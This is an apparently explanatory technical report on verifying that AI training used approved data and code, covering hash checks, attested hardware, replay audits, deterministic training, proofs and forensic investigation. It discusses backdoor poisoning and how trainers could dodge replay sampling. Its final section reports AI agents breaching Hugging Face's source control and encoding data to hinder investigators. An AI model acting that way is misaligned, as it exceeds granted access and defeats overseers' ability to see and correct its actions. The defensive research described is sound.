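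Both authors work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared the same machine with protection on and off. They didn't measure traffic between machines, which they describe as structurally harder to protect. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a single GPU and left distributed training to future research. The 10 to 13% figure may therefore not apply to a run on thousands of machines.

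The developer also has to trust that Intel and NVIDIA designed the isolation correctly, kept their signing keys secret and published the right reference values for their firmware. An attacker who obtained a signing key could forge a report for software that never ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) similarly concludes that the strength of the evidence depends on the hardware's design, current reference values and trust in the vendor.

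Physical access is a particular problem when the developer wants protection from its own staff. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks that tap the memory connections or swap GPUs, as well as side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. Their formal proof assumes that the hardware works as described. *AIBoMGen* cites a history of side-channel weaknesses in Intel's technology as a reason not to depend on it.

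An attestation report describes the software at launch. If engineers can log in to the virtual machine, one of them could later change the loader without changing the report. The reviewed build should therefore have no remote login and run only its own code.

### Choosing where to verify

The developer can also have the operating system check the files. Linux's fs-verity makes a file read-only, stores a Merkle tree with it and checks each block when the machine reads it from disk. It repeats the check if the machine drops a block from memory and reads it again, which makes it useful for memory-mapped data. Because fs-verity works on common local file systems such as ext4, it suits the staged shards.

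The loader still has to compare each file's fs-verity hash with the signed manifest. Otherwise, someone could replace the whole file with another that has its own valid Merkle tree. The fs-verity hash differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the manifest has to list both.

| Method | Cost | What it covers | Who could falsify the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loader | About 170 core-hours to hash the corpus once | Every shard the loader reads, from any cache or disk | Anyone who can change the training code or has root access to the machine |
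| File system | About 8 MB of hashes per shard, plus hashing at each disk read | Every disk read of a protected file, but not whether the program opened the right file | Anyone with root access to the machine |
| Attested hardware | 10 to 13% more training time on one eight-GPU machine; unknown for a large cluster | Which software and settings produced the record; the loader still has to check the data | Someone with a stolen hardware key or physical access, or whoever approves the software build |

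For most runs, the loader check is the best place to start because it adds little overhead and catches stale caches, copying errors and files altered on disk. Adding fs-verity makes sense if the loader uses memory mapping. Attested hardware is worth its cost mainly when the developer can't trust the administrators of its training machines, or when an outside auditor won't accept the developer's word for what it ran.

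### Changes that still pass

If a shard contained poisoned documents when two people approved it, its hash will match at every step. Attestation likewise can't detect a bug that was already in the software when it was approved. If the approved loader has a bug that drops every document in one language, the hardware will correctly report that the approved loader ran. The batch hashes will also match if the auditor rebuilds the batches with the same faulty code, so the auditor should use an independently written program.

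Some training data has no approved version to compare with. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model often learns from text that it generated minutes earlier. The developer can hash and save this text as the run produces it, then use the hashes to detect later changes to the saved copy. But the developer can't use the manifest to tell whether someone altered the text before the first hash.

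A batch hash also doesn't show what the training program did with the batch. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* cautions that its ledger doesn't independently verify that training was carried out correctly. A faulty program could record the right 20 million tokens for step 1,310,000 and then skip the update to the weights. To detect that, the developer has to repeat the step and compare the resulting weights, or obtain a cryptographic proof of the calculation.

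## Replaying parts of training to check the weights

The hash of checkpoint-14 shows whether anyone has changed the weights since the training service recorded them, but not how they were produced. If a program skipped an update, or an engineer edited the weights in a machine's memory, the training service would hash and sign the result, and every later hash check would pass.

Replay tests the training calculation. An auditor loads a state saved earlier in the run, repeats some of the steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. Because the auditor follows the record, replay can't find faults in what the developer approved.

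### Committing before the draw

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a procedure in which one scientist trains a model and another checks the run. Adapted to run 512, it has five steps:

1. At regular intervals, the training program saves its full state: the weights, the optimiser's state, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. The steps between two saves form a segment.
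2. The program hashes the saved state and sends the hash to the tamper-evident log.
3. Once the log's witnesses have signed, the security team generates a random number that decides whether to replay the segment that has just ended.
4. For a drawn segment, an auditor checks the starting state against its logged hash and re-runs the steps on machines that the training staff can't change.
5. The auditor compares the resulting weights with the saved ones and accepts a difference below a set tolerance.

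The auditor has to draw the segments to replay after the trainer has made the commitment. A trainer who knew in advance which segments would be replayed could compute those honestly and tamper with the others.

The saved state needed to restart training is much larger than the 1.4 TB of weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training programs usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. Together these take 12 bytes per parameter, or 8.4 TB. If run 512 lasts 60 days and saves its state every hour, it has 1,440 segments of about 1,740 steps each. The saved states then take up 12 PB, 60 times as much as the corpus.

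The developer doesn't have to keep them all. Nguyen and colleagues delete all but the drawn segments. If each segment has a 1% chance of being drawn, the auditor replays about 14. On the same number of machines, that takes about 14 hours, plus half an hour to load each state at 5 GB/s.

The draws should also be independent. If the auditor announces draws as the run proceeds and the total is fixed at ten, the trainer knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest independent draws to fix it.

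They also point out that their protocol doesn't yet check whether each segment starts where the previous one ended, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. To prevent this, the developer should check that each segment's final hash equals the next segment's starting hash, and that the last state contains the weights in checkpoint-14. These checks need only the hashes, so the developer can run them on all 1,440 segments. They will also reveal any edit to a saved state between segments.

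### What a sample of steps can find

A lasting change is easy to find. If someone had secretly doubled the learning rate throughout launch 2, replaying any one segment of that launch would reveal it.

A change to a single step is much harder to find. Suppose the developer trains checkpoint-14 for another 100,000 steps, saves the state every 100 steps and replays 10 of the 1,000 segments. If someone altered one step, the replay has a 1% chance of finding it. For a 99% chance, the developer would have to replay 990 segments.

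When more steps have changed, the result depends on how the auditor divides up the same 1,000 steps:

| Altered steps | Chance of detection with 10 segments of 100 steps | Chance of detection with 1,000 separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000, filling 10 segments | 9.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000, one in each segment | 100% | over 99.99% |

Drawing steps separately gives a better sample than replaying 100 consecutive steps, which count as only one random draw. But the auditor then needs the saved state from before each drawn step, and the developer can't save a state at every step because each one takes up 8.4 TB.

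The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would all fit in a single training step, filling only about 2% of a 20-million-token batch, although the model may need several steps to learn a backdoor. The loader check catches altered shards with far less computation than replay, so the developer should use replay mainly to find calculation errors and settings that differ from the record. It makes sense to replay a few steps after every restart, in addition to the random segments, because settings are most likely to change then.

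### Why two honest runs differ

Two runs with the same data, settings and random seeds often end with different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits:

```
(100,000,000 + 0.000001) - 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 0.000001 = 0.000001
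```

In the first line, the small number disappears when the computer rounds the sum. A training step involves an enormous number of additions, and their order can change for several reasons:

- **Timing:** A GPU splits a sum among many processing units. In the fastest method, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies from run to run.
- **Hardware:** GPU models have different numbers of processing units and different memory caches, so the software divides the same multiplication differently on each.
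- **Parallel layout:** Large models need several GPUs to compute one layer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies the number of GPUs that share a layer as a critical source of differences.
- **Batch size:** Software may choose another way to split a sum when it processes more or fewer examples together.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that a training run could be repeated exactly on one type of GPU. Across three different types, the weights drifted further apart as training continued, even with the same software version and seed and with the software's deterministic settings switched on.

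An auditor who replays part of run 512 on a smaller cluster or newer GPUs should therefore expect a mismatch, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Replaying short segments limits the mismatch, because each replay starts from the recorded state and the differences have little time to grow.

### What exact repetition requires and costs

If a replay gives exactly the same bits, the auditor can compare hashes and needs no tolerance for numerical differences. This requires the original run and the replay to use the same software, which must fix the order of every sum. It is simplest to keep the same type of GPU and the same parallel layout as well.

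PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode that replaces operations whose results vary between runs, and stops with an error if no replacement exists. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. The developer therefore has to keep the container image from run 512, and enough of the old hardware, for as long as it may want to replay the run.

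Fixing the order of additions can slow training because processing units have to wait their turn. Qiang and colleagues report that it reduces the speed of one operation, the backward pass of attention, by up to 37.9% in a widely used implementation. Attention is the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, and its backward pass works out how to adjust the weights. Qiang and colleagues rescheduled the work so that fewer units wait, which made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times as fast as before. They expect little slowdown in most other operations during ordinary large-scale training, so a whole run should slow by much less than 37.9%.

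Other published overhead figures come from models answering prompts, where batch sizes change constantly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed when the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of about 34% for SGLang, a program that runs language models. According to the same paper, SGLang's developers have extended their method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. These overheads matter there because the model generates its own training text, which a replay also has to reproduce.

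At least one frontier developer reports training this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes software that gives each token the same result wherever it appears in a batch and fixes the order of additions throughout training. In the backward pass of attention, for example, each processing unit writes to its own buffer, and the program adds up the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library because it couldn't provide this guarantee. By the company's own assessment, the overhead is minimal, and it values exact repetition mainly for debugging and for consistent results between training stages. A developer that already trains this way for those reasons can replay training exactly with little added overhead.

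### How much a tolerance lets through

Without exact repetition, the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. Nguyen and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

```
error = distance(replayed end, recorded end) / distance(replayed end, start)
```

An exact replay has an error of 0. If someone secretly doubled the learning rate for one step, the recorded weights will have moved twice as far as the replayed ones, so the error is 1. The error is also 1 if the program skipped the update, leaving the recorded weights unchanged.

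To set the tolerance, Nguyen and colleagues replay segments of a run they know to be honest and multiply the largest error by ten. For their image classifier, whose calculations didn't repeat exactly on the GPU, the tolerance varied from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

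Even a tolerance of 0.05 could let a targeted edit pass. The distance combines the changes in all 700 billion weights of the invented model, so a large change in relatively few of them hardly affects it. Someone could move a million weights about 40 times as far as a typical weight moved in that segment, and the error would still be only about 0.05. The auditor can catch more of these edits by comparing each tensor separately and setting a limit on how much any single weight may differ. But only an exact comparison would reveal an edit no larger than the differences that arise in an honest replay.

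### Making different GPUs agree

Srivastava and colleagues used rounding to remove the differences between results from different GPU types. The trainer calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. The differences start in the last digits, so rounding usually erases them.

Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If the programs rounded to whole numbers, 2.4999 on one GPU would become 2, while 2.5001 on another would become 3. So the trainer logs which way it rounded each value that lies close to a boundary. If the auditor's GPU would round the other way, the auditor follows the log.

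With this method, training runs matched exactly on all pairs of the three GPU types. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The size of the log is the main obstacle for larger models. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 MB per step of 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, the log for the invented corpus would take up about 2 exabytes, 10,000 times as much as the corpus, and a larger model would need more. The developer could avoid storing the log if its own cluster repeats runs exactly and the original run used the same rounding. The developer would then re-create the log for a drawn segment when an auditor with different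 GPUs asked for it.

Calculating in a more precise format also slows the training of large models, which developers train in 16-bit or smaller formats because GPUs process those much faster. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work. They also note that a dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions to produce a preferred model. It would have to be a model that the approved data and settings could produce, but the researchers haven't fully explored what a trainer might achieve this way.

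Later work tries to make the log unnecessary. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes RepDL, which fixes the order of operations and the rounding so that different machines get identical results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* proposes adding numbers in a fixed tree-shaped order that stays the same however many GPUs share a layer. Its tests cover text generation and reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much overhead the method would add to pretraining.

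### From proof-of-learning to SciCheck

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. The trainer saves checkpoints and the order of the data, and a verifier re-runs some of the training steps and accepts small differences in the results. Other researchers later showed that someone could forge such records with less computation than honest training takes.

Srivastava and colleagues responded by replacing the approximate comparison with an exact one, which leaves a forger no tolerance to exploit. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different result, the auditor and the trainer can find where the two runs first differ by comparing hashes halfway through, then repeatedly halving the part that contains the difference. This takes at most 11 comparisons for 1,440 saved states. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes another approach, designing its checks for trainers who have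 a financial incentive to cheat.

SciCheck, the system from Nguyen and colleagues, adds the commitments and random draws described above. It also adds a statistical check, in which the verifier trains a reference model and compares statistics from each step, such as the size of the weight changes, with those the trainer reports.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on 2,700 training runs of three kinds of small model with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In the dishonest runs, the trainer reversed some gradients (the numbers that tell the optimiser how to change each weight), corrupted some training examples, or skipped part of the training and invented the record for that part. The researchers report F1, a score that is high when a checker catches most dishonest runs and rejects few honest ones. A perfect checker scores 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40 in this test.

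| Model | F1 | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.966 | 0% |
| Image classifier | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder (reconstructs its input) | 0.976 | 0% |

Almost all of this accuracy came from replay. Replay alone did as well as the full system on two kinds of model and slightly better on the image classifier. The main statistical check missed every run of the simple classifier and the autoencoder in which the trainer had reversed 10% of the gradients. It also couldn't detect invented records, because the trainer had filled the gaps with statistics from the genuine part of the run. The best detector ranked an invented record as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

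Replay missed some invented records too, mostly because the sample was small. With ten replayed segments, 31 to 49% of runs passed when the trainer had skipped a tenth of the training, and none passed when it had skipped half. Of the 22 image classifier runs that passed with a tenth missing, 21 had no invented segment in the sample. The other was the run whose partly computed segment fell within a loose tolerance. The verifier would need to replay 29 segments to catch at least 95% of runs with a tenth missing. A trainer who altered only one segment would have a 1.5 to 12% chance of being caught.

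Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining, mostly because the verifier trained the reference model. A developer could hardly repeat a 60-day run to get a reference model, and has little reason to, given these results. It can leave out the statistical layer and set the tolerance by replaying honest segments of its own run. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, though the invented model is more than a million times larger than the one tested. The researchers didn't test forgeries designed to pass a replay, so the high F1 scores may not hold against a trainer who prepares for a replay.

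### Replaying single steps as they happen

*Training Witnesses* avoids storing a full state for every step by deciding whether to replay a step as soon as it ends. The program handles each step in this order:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch before the update.
2. It carries out the update and records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
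3. It computes a random-looking number from these entries and a secret. In the tests, this number selected 1% of the steps for replay.
4. For a selected step, it restores the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one in a hash chain.

Hashing all the weights twice per step would be slow, so the program hashes a sketch, a smaller set of numbers it gets by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix. If the sketch reduces a row of 10,000 weights to 100 numbers, an edit must change at least 101 weights in that row to leave the sketch the same. Changing that many weights between steps makes the edit easier to find when the program compares randomly chosen weights.

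The paper reports tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the reference run with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same slowdown would add about 11 days to a 60-day run. The slowdown could be greater on other systems, because the method works best when the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data and the program can copy the weights during that time.

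By replaying 1% of the steps, the method detected nearly all attacks that added, removed or replaced enough text to poison a model, but the altered text was spread evenly over the run. An attacker who used undeclared data in only one step would have a 99% chance of avoiding a replay of that step.

The secret in step 3 is the weakest part of the design. The paper assumes that a dishonest trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage, and the program that holds the secret runs on the same machine. To protect the secret, the design runs this program inside an obfuscated virtual machine, which is software written to be hard to understand. The paper calls it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it unnoticed.

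If that assumption fails, the rest of the protection fails too, because a trainer with the secret could work out in advance which steps the program will replay, or sign a false record. The paper cites an earlier design for hiding an AES cipher key in software, and other cryptographers showed in 2004 how to extract that key. This doesn't show that the newer program can be broken, but the reported tests didn't attack the program itself, only the data, the weights and the sketch.

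The paper also describes a stronger version that cryptographically proves the recording program ran correctly, but it presents the obfuscated program as the faster, practical choice. A developer checking its own staff could more simply keep the secret and run the replay on machines controlled by the security team. The training machines would then need to send the state before and after each selected step, 8.4 TB each time for the invented model, so the team could replay far fewer than 1% of the steps.

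### Proving the calculation instead of repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a trainer show that it followed a stated procedure on committed data without revealing the data or the weights. The verifier checks the proof instead of repeating the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is merely short, so a developer that needs to keep its weights secret should check that a proof system actually hides them.

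Research has moved quickly from small models to large ones. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with a newer proof system for an image classifier. The proof system needed 22 minutes per step, while training and auditing with their method took six seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the resources that larger systems need. VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* both prove steps that train an adapter for a large language model. zkLLMPoT proves only that a finished checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor.

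| System | Model size | Reported time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step |
| Image classifier proof (2024) | 10 million | 22 minutes per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per adapter step |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per adapter step |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds per check of a checkpoint |

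The times come from different hardware and cover different calculations, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Producing VeriLoRA's proofs takes about 1,000 times as long as running the training steps. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, one proof took 327 seconds and was too large for a GPU with 40 GB of memory. Checking the proofs took 14 to 31% as long as producing them, so verification isn't always quick either.

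If proving time grew in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of text, proving one 20-million-token step of run 512 would take a single GPU more than five years. It would probably take longer, because run 512 updates all the weights, not just an adapter. Some earlier systems reduced the computation by proving only randomly chosen steps, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Like replaying a sample, this will usually miss a single altered step.

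The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers before the proof. This removes the rounding differences between GPUs, but the proof then covers the converted calculation, not an ordinary floating-point run. A developer that wants to prove its training has to plan for this conversion before the run starts.

A developer checking its own weights already has the data and the saved states, so replay takes far less computation than proofs. Proofs are more useful when an outside auditor is not allowed to see the weights. Given the computation they currently require, they suit short adapter runs on models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

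## Investigating a mismatch

A scan, a loader check or a replay can show that an artefact differs from its record, but not why. An investigator must find out what changed, when, and which runs used the changed version. The developer can then decide how much training to discard.

### The first steps

Suppose the weekly scan of cluster A finds that shard 41,207 doesn't match the manifest. The investigator, who shouldn't be one of the cluster's administrators, takes five steps:

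1. Stop the runs that read this copy, and keep new ones from starting. A stopped run loses about half an hour while it reloads its saved state. Letting it continue could waste far more.
2. Preserve the copy and its logs. Note the file's owner and dates, copy the file to write-once storage and hash the copy. Then save the changelog, the transfer records and the machines' own logs, starting with whichever the system will delete soonest.
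3. Read the shard again from a different machine, and make sure the bytes come from disk and not from a copy in memory.
4. Hash the same shard at the origin and on the other clusters. If only cluster A's copy is wrong, the change happened during or after the transfer to cluster A. If every copy has the same wrong hash, the origin or the shared transfer job is the likelier source.
5. Compare the preserved copy, byte by byte, with one that matches the signed manifest. Record where each difference starts and how long it is.

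Restoring the shard before step 2 destroys the only copy of the altered bytes, an easy mistake to make because a restore takes seconds. Rebuilding a machine also destroys evidence, so the investigator should first save its disk and, if an intruder may still be active, the contents of its memory.

If the second read gives the right hash, the first machine's memory or network link probably garbled the data. But a compromised storage server could also produce this result by sending different bytes to different machines. The investigator should therefore log the failed read, repeat it on the first machine, and test that machine before using it again.

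### What the changed bytes look like

Accidental changes tend to line up with hardware boundaries regardless of what the data means, while someone trying to influence a model usually has to leave text that the training program can still read.

| Difference | Likely accident | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | A fault in memory or on a data link | Memory-error logs, and other files that passed through the same machine |
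| A run of zeros that starts and ends on a 4,096-byte boundary | A disk write that never finished | Disk and file-system errors from around the same time |
| A file that stops early | An interrupted copy or a full disk | The transfer job's exit record |
| Well-formed documents with different text | A script run on the wrong directory | The account that wrote the file, and what else it wrote |

The last row is the most suspicious, especially if the new documents share an unusual phrase or someone has padded them to keep the file's size the same. But a careless engineer can also produce well-formed changes, and even a hardware fault can. In a text file the digits 1 and 3 differ by a single bit, so one flip could turn a learning rate of 0.00015 into 0.00035.

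### How often hardware corrupts data

Silent data corruption is an accidental error that changes data without raising an alarm. The best-known storage figures are old. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, cites a six-month study from 2007 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. CERN wrote about 97 PB across 3,000 machines and found 128 MB permanently corrupted, with 500 errors on 100 of the machines. That is roughly one error per 194 TB written, or one per copy of the invented corpus. The errors clustered on a few machines, though, so one replica might have several and another none. The paper also cites a 2008 study by the storage company NetApp, in which cheaper "nearline" disks corrupted data at ten times the rate of enterprise drives.

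*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites more recent figures for training. Silent corruption disrupted Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta had six such incidents during 54 days of training. At those rates, the 60-day run 512 would have between four and nine incidents, counting only the errors that somebody noticed. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in the same 54 days, so Meta attributed only 1.4% of them to silent corruption.

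Most server memory carries error-correcting codes, which repair one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that these codes can miss three or more flips and don't cover errors that a processor makes while calculating. A calculation error can make the result of a replay differ from the recorded weights even when nobody has changed them.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines silent hardware errors on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Identical models were trained on a faulty machine and a healthy one, with software that fixed the order of every calculation, so any difference came from the hardware. In single training steps, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' size. Over longer pretraining, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stayed similar while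 the weights drifted apart. During fine-tuning, some machines caused sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the weights.

Neither a normal loss curve nor a clean test of the suspect machine rules out a hardware fault. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, three of the 15 faulty machines made no errors. Others made errors in bursts, and some machines passed their checks before training but failed them afterwards.

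Automatic detectors miss many of these errors too. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested one by injecting faults into the forward pass, the part of a training step that computes the model's predictions. The detector caught 71% of the faults in a model with about a billion parameters and 63% in a smaller one. When a fault altered only ten numbers, it caught 41 to 43%. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. At that rate, a run of 2.5 million steps would have roughly 1,500 false alarms, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Each alarm requires repeating only one step, so even 1,500 would add less than an hour to run 512.

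To find out whether a mismatch came from a hardware error or an edit, the investigator can repeat the replay on two other machines. If the two new replays agree exactly, the investigator can look at where the recorded weights differ from them. A calculation error early in the segment usually spreads to most of the weights as later steps build on it. If the recorded weights match the replays everywhere except in one layer, the change probably happened after the last update, either in memory or during the save.

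### Damage can be deliberate

An intruder who knows how investigators think can make a change look accidental. Zeroing the blocks that hold certain documents removes those documents from training but looks like a failed disk write. Flipping one bit can change a setting.

The investigator can test whether a mismatch is accidental by estimating how likely a random error was to occur at that location. If errors hit bytes at random, a 4 KB configuration file will have only one for every 50 billion in the 200 TB corpus. A single flipped bit in the learning rate is therefore much more suspicious than one in the middle of a web page. It is also hard to blame a faulty disk if several damaged blocks all contain documents on the same subject.

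For weights, experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues suggest also checking whether the flipped bits are concentrated in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. They flipped bits during matrix multiplications and found that only exponent flips noticeably raised the model's loss or produced invalid values. Half the bits in the 16-bit format they used belong to the exponent, so 20 random flips in a checkpoint would all hit exponent bits only about once in a million times. But a defective chip may damage the same bit position repeatedly, so the investigator should also look for the same pattern in unrelated files from that machine.

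The developer should treat the mismatch as a possible intrusion until the evidence points to a particular fault, such as a memory error logged at the time of the change on the machine that handled the data.

### Dating the change

Suppose the difference in shard 41,207 is 300 rewritten documents, about 1.2 MB of text. All are well formed and contain the same odd string of letters, and the file is still exactly 1,000,000,000 bytes long.

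The scan found the mismatch at 14:20 on 11 March. The hash was still correct when the scan last read the shard, at 10:40 on 3 March, so the change happened between those two times. Eight days of logs from a cluster with 40 engineers is a lot to search, but the investigator can narrow the window with any other record of what the shard contained.

Two runs had read it in the meantime. One was a short test whose loader logged the approved hash, and the other was run 520, a 60-day run that began on 15 February. An engineer investigating slow loading had made run 520 read directly from Lustre and switched off the loader's hash check, but the program still recorded a hash for each batch.

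The random seed shows that run 520 used the shard in steps 870,001 to 870,013. The investigator rebuilds those 13 batches from the approved shard, and none of their hashes match the record. The investigator then rebuilds them from the preserved copy, and all 13 match. Run 520 therefore trained on the altered version in the preserved copy, not a third version.

| Time | Evidence | Version of the shard |
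|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:40 | Weekly scan | Approved |
| 6 March, 09:15 | Loader record from the test run | Approved |
| 8 March, 02:07 | Batch hashes from run 520 | Altered |
| 11 March, 14:20 | Weekly scan | Altered |

The window is now 41 hours, down from eight days. In that period the Lustre changelog has only one entry for the file, which records an engineer's account closing it at 23:52 on 7 March after writing to it. The transfer job has no record of a copy at that time. The investigator can now examine that account but does not yet know who was responsible.

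The times should come from the tamper-evident log where possible, because a program can fake a modification date and machines' clocks can disagree. Someone could also have altered the shard in February and restored it before the 3 March scan, so the investigator should check the batches of every run that has used the shard since its approval.

### Finding the affected checkpoints

Run 520 saves its state every hour, and the developer keeps a week of these saves. The last save before the model trained on the rewritten documents was at 02:00 on 8 March, after step 869,736. The 84 saves since then were all made after it had trained on them.

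Other models may have inherited the problem. The investigator searches the provenance statements for any that list one of those 84 saves as an input, then for any that list the resulting models, and so on. If a colleague started a fine-tuning run from the save of 10 March, the developer has to withdraw the resulting model too. The release service adds all the affected weights to its signed list of rejected manifests, so that no cluster loads them by mistake.

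The earlier saves also need checking, because whoever rewrote this shard may have altered others and restored them after the run read them. The investigator can rebuild every batch up to step 869,736 from the approved corpus. That means reading about 70 TB, which takes four hours at 5 GB/s if there are enough processors for the tokenising. If all the hashes match, the save from 02:00 on 8 March came from approved data.

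### Restoring, resuming or retraining

The developer has three options:

| Option | When it is enough | Training lost in run 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the shard and carry on | No run read the altered version, or the damage was accidental and trivial | None beyond the pause |
| Resume from an earlier save | The first affected step is known, and a clean save from before it exists | 84 hours |
| Retrain from the start | No clean save exists, or nobody can tell when the changes began | 24 days |

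The developer should resume from the save at step 869,736. In tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, fewer than the 300 here, and the evidence is mixed on whether later training removes one. Resuming from that save means repeating three and a half days of a 60-day run, a moderate delay that is worth accepting to avoid the risk.

If the mismatch were instead a single zeroed block of 4,096 bytes with a matching disk error, it would affect about one document in 50 billion. The developer could reasonably restore the shard and let the run continue, provided that two people approve the exception and log it.

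Before resuming run 520, engineers restore the shard from a copy that matches the manifest, lock the suspect account and switch the loader's hash check back on. They should also start a full scan of cluster A. The run can resume before the scan finishes, because the loader will now reject any other altered shard.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that agents running on OpenAI models had obtained write access to its source control, and it had to find out whether they had changed anything.

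Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), but described container images and published packages as "verified clean". "No evidence of tampering" means only that investigators had found no sign of a change, whereas "verified clean" is a claim that they had checked the files and confirmed they were clean.

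Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary of the report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, investigators found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and the published images and packages matched their expected digests (hashes).

| Finding | Main evidence | How it could be wrong |
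|---|---|---|
| Published images and packages are unchanged | Matching digests | Someone altered the expected digests too, or altered a release before its digest was recorded |
| Nobody made unauthorised changes to source code | Review of commits, branches and workflows | Reviewers mistook a change made under a stolen identity for an engineer's work |
| Other public models, datasets and Spaces are unaffected | Apparently the reconstructed record of the agents' actions | The action that changed one is missing from the recovered logs |

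The digest comparison is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on knowing what the agents did. If they had altered an image and erased every log entry about it, the image's digest would still have changed.

A valid signature would have been weaker evidence. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a package registry's signature shows only that a download matches what someone uploaded. If an intruder uploads a release with a stolen access token, the registry signs that too.

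The finding on source code required judgement as well as comparison. Git gives every commit a hash that also covers its predecessors, so comparing the repository with a copy made before the break-in and kept on an engineer's laptop would expose any new or rewritten commit. But hundreds of the new commits may be legitimate, and somebody has to decide which ones are. The investigator can ask each author to confirm their own.

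The third finding rests on logs with known gaps. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which describes about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". Investigators reconstructed these actions from some of the agents' logs, retrieved from an outside machine, and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. An action that left no entry in either set of logs would not be among the 17,600.

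Even the log entries that survived were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as access tokens, that investigators found after decoding. A search that finds nothing on the first day is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

The agents' logs may also contain errors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI-driven attack. An investigator should check important entries in an agent's log against a system the agent didn't control.

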